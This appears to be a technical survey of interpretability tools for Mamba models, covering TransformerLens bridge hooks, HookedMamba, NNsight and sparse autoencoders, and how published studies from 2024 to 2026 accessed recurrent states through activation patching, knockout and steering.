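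Code written for HookedMamba can go wrong in the bridge because similar hook names refer to different tensors. HookedMamba's `hook_ssm_output` is the recurrence's output before the gate, while the bridge's `hook_ssm_out` is the update of the whole layer. HookedMamba's `hook_conv` puts tokens before channels and has no surplus positions. The bridge puts channels first, so an index meant for the sixth token selects the sixth channel of every token. With 2,304 channels and a short text, the index is still in range and PyTorch raises no error.

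Neither generation has a hook on the per-token state. TransformerLens describes its Mamba-2 mixer as an opaque wrapper. It passes the layer's input through a hook point, calls Hugging Face's `torch_forward` for the whole computation, and passes the result through another hook point. The hooks on `in_proj`, `conv1d` and the inner normalization fire because Hugging Face's code calls those modules.

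`torch_forward` is the plain PyTorch version of Mamba-2's layer, which Hugging Face uses when the Triton kernels aren't available. The bridge therefore runs the same code on every machine, but it doesn't benefit from the kernels on a GPU that has them installed. `torch_forward` uses the chunked algorithm when it processes a whole text, so a hook inside it still couldn't read h between the chunk ends.

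The bridge exposes more of the computation for some attention layers. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, the component for attention with ALiBi, a method of encoding token positions, recomputes the attention itself instead of leaving it to Hugging Face, and passes every stage through a hook point, including the attention pattern. A mixer component with its own scan loop could expose h in the same way, but its developers would have to check that loop against Hugging Face's, as they would with a port.

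The bridge has no hook on h, but it exposes enough for a researcher to recompute h. For Mamba-2, the researcher can take x and B from the output of `conv1d`, after trimming and SiLU, and Δ from the output of `in_proj`, then recompute the states as in the section on memory. Both adapters also have a `create_stateful_cache` function that builds the cache for token-by-token generation. With this cache, a researcher can step through a text and read or edit h between tokens.

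### The convolution hook during generation

The hook on `conv1d` stops firing when a model generates text. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.depthwise_conv1d module*, Hugging Face's Mamba and Mamba-2 layers call the convolution as a module only during prefill. For each new token, they read `conv1d.weight` and multiply by it directly.

If a researcher removes one channel with a hook on `conv1d` and then generates 50 tokens, the removal applies to the prompt but not to the tokens after it. The output doesn't show this. The channel's state still carries the effect of the removal for a while, so the text may differ from an unedited run and look like a successful intervention. The researcher can detect the problem by counting how often the hook fires and checking for a mismatch with a hook on `in_proj`, which should fire at every step.

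TransformerLens documents two ways around it. One is to compute the convolution's output for the new token from the stored inputs and the weights, which are available as `conv1d.original_component.weight`. For a channel with stored inputs (1, 2, 0, 3) and weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the weighted sum is 1.7. Released Mamba models also add a bias, so a bias of 0.05 would make the output 1.75. This only lets you read the output, because the model doesn't use the recomputed value.

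The other option is to call `forward()` for every new token instead of `generate()`. Without a cache, each call processes the whole text again and calls `conv1d` as a module, so edits also take effect. The number of tokens processed grows quickly, however. For a prompt of 100 tokens and 50 new ones, `generate()` processes 149 tokens, while repeated forward passes process 6,225. Passing a cache to `forward()` would bring the problem back, because the model would again use the weights directly.

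Researchers who only want to analyse generated text can generate it first, then call `run_with_cache` once on the prompt and answer together, so that the hook receives every position. In half precision, the values may differ slightly from those computed during generation.

### Computing Mamba-2's attention-like grid

TransformerLens also includes a function that computes a version of the previous section's grid M for each Mamba-2 head. It follows the attention view of Mamba in Ali et al. (2025). A researcher runs the model once and passes the cache to the function:

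```
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text)
M = compute_effective_attention(bridge, cache, layer=5)
```

The formula is M = L ⊙ (C Bᵀ), where ⊙ stands for elementwise multiplication. In this formula, L is a grid of decay factors and not the number of tokens. The function computes M in four steps:

1. It takes B and C for every token from the output of `conv1d`, and the numbers for Δ from the output of `in_proj`.
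2. It reads the parameters `A_log` and `dt_bias`, which hold one number per head, and obtains Δ and the head's decay rate A.
3. It fills L with the accumulated decay. The entry for output token i and input token j is exp(A · (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i)), or zero if j comes after i.
4. It multiplies each entry by the product C_i · B_j.

By default, the result leaves out the factor Δ_j with which the layer scales each token's input. Setting `include_dt_scaling=True` multiplies column j by Δ_j. Only this version satisfies the exact equation

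```
y_i = sum over j ≤ i of M_ij x_j  +  D x_i
```

and it matches the previous section's grid, where B already included Δ.

Scaling by step size can change which token seems to matter. Suppose a head has A = −1 and the step sizes for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. For the third token, let the products with B be 2, 1 and −1. The accumulated decays are exp(−0.9) = 0.407, exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and 1. The default row is then (0.81, 0.82, −1), so the first two tokens appear to contribute about equally. With the scaling, the row is (0.08, 0.57, −0.2), and the second token has about seven times the weight of the first. The default grid doesn't show that the model wrote the first token to its state with a small step size. The scaled version is the right one for questions about what a token contributes to the output.

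A researcher can use the bridge to check the sum above by comparing it with y, which the inner normalization receives as its first input. A mismatch would point to a wrong split of the columns or a missing SiLU.

Because memory use grows with the square of the text's length, TransformerLens recommends the function for at most about 2,000 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the grids for one layer of mamba2-370m take 512 MiB in float32. Omitting the layer number returns all 48 layers in one 24 GiB tensor. The same call would need 128 GiB for Mamba-Codestral-7B, so it makes sense to process one layer at a time and keep only a summary of each. The all-layer call also raises an error if any layer isn't a Mamba-2 layer, which can happen in a hybrid model.

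TransformerLens doesn't document a counterpart for Mamba-1. Mamba-1's channels have separate decay rates, so one layer of mamba-370m would need 2,048 grids, which would take up 8 GiB for 1,024 tokens.

The function only analyses a finished run, so changing an entry of M has no effect on the model. To cut the link between two tokens, as in the previous section, a researcher has to edit y_i at the inner normalization and use the scaled version of M.

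### Rewriting against wrapping

A wrapper runs the original model code, so it avoids the copying errors that a port can introduce, but it exposes only the values that the code passes through modules. A port can expose any value its author chooses.

| | HookedMamba | NNsight | TransformerLens bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs | Its own PyTorch loop, or official kernels on request | The wrapped model's code | Hugging Face's code |
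| Recurrent models | Mamba-1 | Any that run in PyTorch | Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and some hybrids |
| Reading h_t | Hook for every token | From the cache, one token at a time; possibly through `.source` | From the cache, one token at a time; otherwise recompute |
| Patching h_t in one forward pass | Direct | Correction to the layer's output | Correction to the layer's output |
| Most likely cause of breakage | Changes in TransformerLens | Changes in module and call names | Changes in Hugging Face's code |

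Wrapping has a clear advantage in fidelity, although the bridge reproduces Hugging Face's model, whose slow path differs slightly from the official kernels in half precision. TransformerLens has a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with Hugging Face's, but both Mamba adapters list their `applicable_phases` as empty. If this setting refers to the test suite's phases, as its name suggests, the automatic tests may skip Mamba altogether. Comparing the bridge's scores with those of the unwrapped model takes a few lines of code and is worth doing before any experiment.

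General wrappers exist to support many architectures. NNsight needs no preparation for a new architecture because it wraps whatever modules it finds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in Mamba as an example. The TransformerLens bridge needs an adapter for each architecture but gives similar models the same hook names, so a researcher can, for instance, write one residual-stream experiment and run it on both a transformer and a Mamba model.

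Wrapping reduces the upkeep but doesn't remove it. The hook on `conv1d` works only if Hugging Face's code calls that module, and its developers can change that at any time without affecting the model's output. Names in NNsight's `.source` depend on individual lines of code. Larson plans tools that generate the outline of an adapter, including one based on the language model Claude, which would make adapters easier to add and repair. He also intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version of TransformerLens, which makes it more likely that a new release will break MambaLens.

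For many experiments, the choice of tool depends on which parts of the model the researcher needs to access. A wrapper is enough to find which layers matter or to steer a model through its residual stream, and it lets the researcher keep the fast kernels. Patching h at every layer and token is simpler in HookedMamba, where each patch is a one-line function. The correction to `out_proj` makes the same sweep possible with a wrapper, but the researcher has to write and test the formula. This extra work is hard to avoid for Mamba-2 models, which HookedMamba doesn't support.

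### Sparse autoencoder tools

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers train them because the entries, called features, are often easier to understand than single channels. SAELens, a widely used library for training them, has code for Mamba. According to the page of recurrentlens, a newer package, SAELens issue #311 about Mamba was open from October 2024 until at least May 2026. The Mamba code was at least partly usable in that period, since *Mamba Interpretability*, a small project that trains sparse autoencoders on Mamba, relied on SAELens, and its author last changed the project's code in December 2024.

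Other programmers wrote separate trainers instead of waiting for a fix. AlignmentResearch's *sae-k-sparse-mamba*, a copy of a repository by Ensign, trains autoencoders on the residual stream of Hugging Face models. It computes activations during training instead of first saving them to disk, which would take about 307 GB in float32 for one layer of mamba-130m over 100 million tokens.

recurrentlens promises a design that treats the recurrent state and the selective scan as central. In June 2026 it was an alpha release, and its own page marked every function in its interface as a scaffold. The package's files had already reached version 0.1.1. The page still listed three trained autoencoders, for layers 2, 6 and 10 of mamba-130m, as planned for that version, and it offered none for download. The author had no GPU and left the training to a notebook that others can run. By default, the training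 function uses 200,000 tokens, enough to test that the code works, while the target for serious use is at least 100 million.

By default, the package trains autoencoders on the output of `out_proj`, the layer's update to the residual stream, rather than on the state. An ordinary hook can read this value even when the fast kernels are in use. The package's author lists as an open question whether these autoencoders find features with a single clear meaning.

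Training on h would require a much larger autoencoder. In mamba-130m, the layer's update has 768 numbers per token, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features needs about 25 million weights. The state has 24,576 numbers per token, so an autoencoder with the same number of features would need about 805 million weights, six times the size of the model. One could train on a single channel's 16 state entries or on a projection of the state, but this might miss features spread over many channels.

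*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a 2026 blog post, uses transcoders instead. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so it replaces the Mamba layer's computation instead of describing one of its values. The post derives formulas for tracing how a feature at one token affects features at later tokens through the selective scan. These formulas need the scan's coefficients at every token, which hooks can supply, but not a stored copy of h.

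## How published studies reached the internals, 2024 to 2026

Much of the published work on Mamba, like the Mambacoders post, did not use a stored copy of h. Researchers mostly asked how one token influences another or what a layer adds to the residual stream, and they can answer both questions without h_t. They got the values they did need in different ways. They often leave the method out of their papers, so their code is sometimes the only record.

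### Attention patterns from a private copy of Mamba

In March 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's recurrence is equivalent to a kind of attention. Multiplying out the recurrence gives, for each channel, a number that describes how strongly the input at token j influences the output at token i:

```
α_ij = sum over n of  C_i[n] · Ā_(j+1)[n] · … · Ā_i[n] · B̄_j[n]
```

This is the Mamba-1 counterpart of the grid M in Mamba-2, with one grid per channel instead of one per head. The smallest version of Vision Mamba, a Mamba model that classifies images, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads.

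The formula contains Ā, B̄ and C but not h. A program can compute all three before the scan starts, so Ali and colleagues didn't need to open up the scan kernel. They did need code that keeps these values. Ali and colleagues published their own copies of the Mamba package (version 1.1.1) and the fused convolution package, and tell users to install these copies. In their example notebook, the user sets a flag on one layer, runs the model and reads the finished grids from the layer:

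```
mixer = model.layers[6].mixer
mixer.compute_attn_matrix = True
out = model(image)
grids = mixer.attn_matrix_a     # images × channels × tokens × tokens
```

A second attribute, `attn_matrix_b`, apparently holds the grids for the other direction, since Vision Mamba processes each image forwards and backwards. The flag is in the Python layer, so the extra computation probably runs outside the compiled kernel.

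Each image in the notebook has only 197 tokens, so the grids are small. For the smallest Vision Mamba, one layer's grids in one direction take 57 MiB in float32. A text of 1,024 tokens needs 27 times as much memory per channel.

Explaining a single prediction takes only one row of each grid, the row for the last token. In the 2025 version of the paper, Ali and colleagues describe how to compute it cheaply by going backwards through the text with a running product. For example, take one channel with one state entry, three tokens, Ā_2 = 0.5, Ā_3 = 0.8, B̄ = (1, 2, 1) and C_3 = 2:

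- Token 3 has the weight 2 · 1 = 2.
- For token 2, the running product is 0.8, and the weight is 2 · 0.8 · 2 = 3.2.
- For token 1, the running product is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, and the weight is 2 · 0.4 · 1 = 0.8.

Each step reuses the previous product, so the time grows linearly with the length of the text. For mamba-370m and 1,024 tokens, one layer's rows take 8 MiB, while its full grids take 8 GiB.

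Ali and colleagues tested the method on language models by hiding all the words of an input and restoring them in order of their estimated relevance. A good explanation restores the model's answer quickly. On the ARC-Easy question set, their method scored 0.915 for a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.918 for one with 2.8 billion. An established method for transformers scored 0.909 and 0.920 on Pythia models of similar size. Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to compare the two architectures, because each method suits only its own kind of model. Two small Mamba-2 models scored 0.872 and 0.885.

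These results depend on setting negative scores to zero, which discards information because entries in Mamba's grids can be negative. When Ali and colleagues kept the negative scores, the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.915 to 0.756. The method may therefore be good at ranking the words that support an answer, but it is less suited to finding words that count against it.

The notebook also differs from the formulas in the paper. The paper's rollout method combines the grids of successive layers by multiplying the matrices of all layers. By default, the published code uses only the last nine of the 24 layers, and it rescales each row to add up to one. For the method that also uses gradients, the paper averages the gradients over channels, while the code takes the largest positive one. A researcher who reimplements the method from the paper alone will probably get different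 pictures from the same model.

Keeping a private copy of the model code has other drawbacks. The setup instructions specify PyTorch 2.1.1 and CUDA 11.8, and the copied package can't reproduce the Mamba-2 results because it has no Mamba-2 layer.

### Names in layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used HookedMamba because they needed to change the model's internal values during a run. They studied mamba-370m, mostly with activation patching. Their test sentences introduce three friends, then break off just before naming the person who receives a present from two of them. The model should complete the sentence with the third friend's name.

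| Question | Value they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers matter? | Each layer's input | Layers 0 and 39 have the largest effects |
| Which layers can the model do without? | Each layer's update, set to zero | About half of them, but neither 0 nor 39 |
| Which layers must move information between tokens? | The recurrence half of the input projection | Layers 39 and 15 in every case |
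| How do names enter layer 39? | Single terms of the convolution | One token after the name |
| Can one name stand in for another? | x in layer 39 | Yes, in more than 95 percent of cases |
| Where does the state matter? | h after each token | From the token after the name to the last token |
| Where does the layer's update matter? | The update at each token | Only at the last token |

For the third question, they first gave the convolution and the scan corrupted inputs in every layer, while the gate still received the correct values. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until the model got about 90 percent of the answers right. Layer 39 was always the first choice. The model needs layer 0, but that layer was missing from 82 percent of the final sets, so it seems to process each token mostly by itself.

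Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's four terms separately and found that layer 39 picks up a name through the term for the previous token. They also found that the term for t−3 is always zero in mamba-370m, which they attribute to a likely bug in Mamba's training code. The convolution in this model therefore reaches back only two tokens, so a researcher who erases h has to account for two later positions instead of three.

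To swap one name for another, they averaged x at the token after each name, using 50 to 100 examples for every name and position. Overwriting x with the new name's average worked adequately, but subtracting the old name's average and adding the new one's worked better, possibly because x contains more than the name. Suppose x is (3, 1), the average for "John" is (2, 0) and the average for "Mary" is (0, 2). Replacing John with Mary by overwriting gives (0, 2) and loses the remaining (1, 1), which may describe the rest of the sentence. Subtracting and adding gives (1, 3), which keeps it.

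The averages for the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable with each other, but much less so with the averages for the two names that appear for the second time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the model represents names linearly, with a separate representation for a repeated name.

Together, the last two rows of the table suggest that the layer stores the names in h shortly after reading them and carries them to the end of the sentence, where it writes the answer into the residual stream. In a further check on a reduced version of the model, removing all connections from layer 39 to later layers except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

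Only the state sweep strictly required HookedMamba. Module hooks on Hugging Face's slow path reach the other values, but a hook that replaces x has to overwrite the existing tensor in place. The scan uses x directly, and `x_proj` uses it to compute Δ, B and C. If the hook gives `x_proj` a new tensor instead, only these coefficients change, and the scan still reads the old x.

The port supported only Mamba-1, which ruled out a comparison with Mamba-2. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso always replaced all 32,768 numbers of a layer's state h at once, so their results don't show which channels hold the names, although the same hook could have replaced a single channel. They also tried to visualize how Δ adds and removes information but didn't find the plots very helpful.

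### Locating, editing and cutting

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to look for where Mamba recalls facts. Components in the middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the subject (for example, the end of a person's name), and later layers mattered most at the last token of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in transformers.

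They also inserted new facts by changing weights, which requires less access than patching. A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix W so that one input k produces a chosen output v:

```
W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (k · k)
```

If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 2), the edit changes the first row of W to (1.4, 0.8) and leaves the second as (0, 1). The new matrix maps (1, 2) to (3, 2) and still maps (2, −1), which is perpendicular to k, to itself. Practical editing methods choose the direction of the change more carefully, to protect other facts. An edit like this works even on Mamba's fastest code path, but to find k, the researcher has to record the matrix's input once on a path where hooks fire.

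Sharma and colleagues probably used NNsight, because its developers cite a study of factual recall that appears to be theirs. If so, module inputs and outputs were enough for most of their work.

The remaining experiment adapts attention knockout, which blocks the path from one token to another and measures how the answer changes. Endy and colleagues also used knockout in 2025, on both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. The subtraction that cuts a single link in Mamba-2 also works in Mamba-1 if applied to each channel with α_ij. The subtraction requires the coefficients but not h or a full grid.

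A knockout in the scan can fail to remove the intended token's information, because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the scan starts. At layer 39, for example, information about a name enters the state one token late, so cutting the link from the name's own position would leave most of that information in place. The researcher would also have to cut the links from the following positions, which removes whatever those tokens contribute themselves. Transformers have no such convolution before attention, so knockouts that look the same in the two architectures may remove different things.

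### Steering through the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV:

- Contrastive activation addition steers a model with the average difference between its activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.
- The tuned lens translates the vectors between layers into predictions of the next token.
- Probes look for correct answers inside models that were trained to give false ones under certain conditions.

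Most of these techniques worked. The tuned lens needs only the residual stream, and the other two methods can also use it, so the scan doesn't need to change.

Paulo and colleagues also found that using the compressed state could improve some of the methods. This requires access to h, but perhaps only to the last state after a prefill, which a program can edit in either model without rewriting the scan.

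Steering h differs from steering the residual stream because h decays. With Δ = 0.1, a value added once to a state entry with A = −1 shrinks to 37 percent of its size after ten tokens, while one added to an entry with A = −16 practically disappears. Adding the vector after every token makes it accumulate until the first entry holds 10.5 times the added amount and the second holds 1.25 times, so the vector in the state no longer points in the direction the researcher chose. Dividing the additions by these factors corrects this as long as Δ stays constant, but in real text Δ changes at each token.

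### Sparse features, and a few directions that matter

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found that most features in the two models are quite similar. How closely features correspond depends partly on how complicated they are, so the researchers designed a comparison that cancels out this effect and estimates how much of the difference between the models comes from the architecture.

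They also found that both models use the same algorithm for induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text. They call one difference the "Off-by-One motif". Judging by the name, it may be the same one-token shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw in layer 39. If this shift is common in Mamba, anyone who patches h should include the position after the token of interest.

A module hook is enough to compare features, but following the induction algorithm through a layer also requires values from the scan, as does the feature tracing in the Mambacoders post. Wang and colleagues caution that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between architectures. The researchers had not yet used automated tools to measure how similar the induction circuits are.

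*WriteSAE* (2026) is about sparse autoencoders for the recurrent state, according to its subtitle. In Mamba-2, each token adds the product of two vectors to a head's state, and an autoencoder trained on those vectors would have a much smaller input than one trained on the state. The paper's name suggests that it may work on these writes.

A paper at ICML 2026 is about bottlenecks in activation subspaces, small sets of directions that much of a model's behaviour depends on. If the directions are in a module's output, a hook can project the output onto them and scale the result, but if they are in h, the researcher needs one of the methods for editing the recurrence.

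### Who touched h

The table covers the studies that describe their target clearly enough to be classified. The third column gives the minimum access each method requires, which may be less than the researchers used.

| Study | Values it needed | Least access required | Route taken | Involves h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Ā, B̄ and C | Module hooks and the learned weights | Own copy of the Mamba package | No |
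| Sharma and colleagues | Component outputs, weights, links between tokens | Module hooks and the learned weights | Probably NNsight | Not necessarily |
| Paulo and colleagues | Residual stream and compressed state | Module hooks and the cache | Unclear | Yes |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Values throughout the layer, and h at every token | Edits inside the recurrence | HookedMamba | Yes |
| *Towards Universality* | Activations for autoencoders, induction circuit | Module hooks, at least for the features | Unclear | Unclear |
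| Mambacoders post | Layer inputs and outputs, scan coefficients | Module hooks | Unclear | No |
| *WriteSAE* | Recurrent state, or what tokens write to it | Depends on the target | Unclear | Yes, by its subtitle |

Three of the seven studies are about the recurrent state, and only Ensign and Garriga-Alonso clearly replaced h at every token. Module hooks and learned weights are enough for two others, and probably for most of the work in the remaining two. These counts are only a rough guide, because there are so few studies and it is unclear how four of them reached the internals.

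The models were small, with 370 million parameters in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's study and at most 2.8 billion in Ali and colleagues'. Ali and colleagues explain that no Mamba models comparable to the largest transformers existed for them to test. They could have tested a somewhat larger model, though, since they cite Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters.

The fused kernel might explain both patterns. Poor access to h would discourage researchers from studying it, and slow replacement code would keep them on small models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's work somewhat supports the first explanation, because their state sweep depended on a port that one of them had written.

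The speed argument is weaker for short prompts. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 64 layers, so a sweep over every layer and position of a 20-token prompt requires 1,280 runs of 1,280 scan steps each. With four launches per step at 10 microseconds each, the sweep takes about 66 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for mamba-370m, so the larger model would also have been practical. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well.

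The first pattern has another explanation. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether transformer methods carry over to Mamba. Those methods work on the residual stream, layer outputs and attention patterns, and transformers have nothing quite like h, so researchers with perfect access to h might still have started with the same experiments. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had a hook on every state but used h only for the patching sweep and a set of similarity plots.

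The tooling is therefore a plausible cause, but these studies don't confirm it. Neither Ensign and Garriga-Alonso nor Ali and colleagues list access to h among their limitations. Ali and colleagues instead list the computing resources needed for the attention grids, which would grow with the square of the text's length even if the kernel returned every state.
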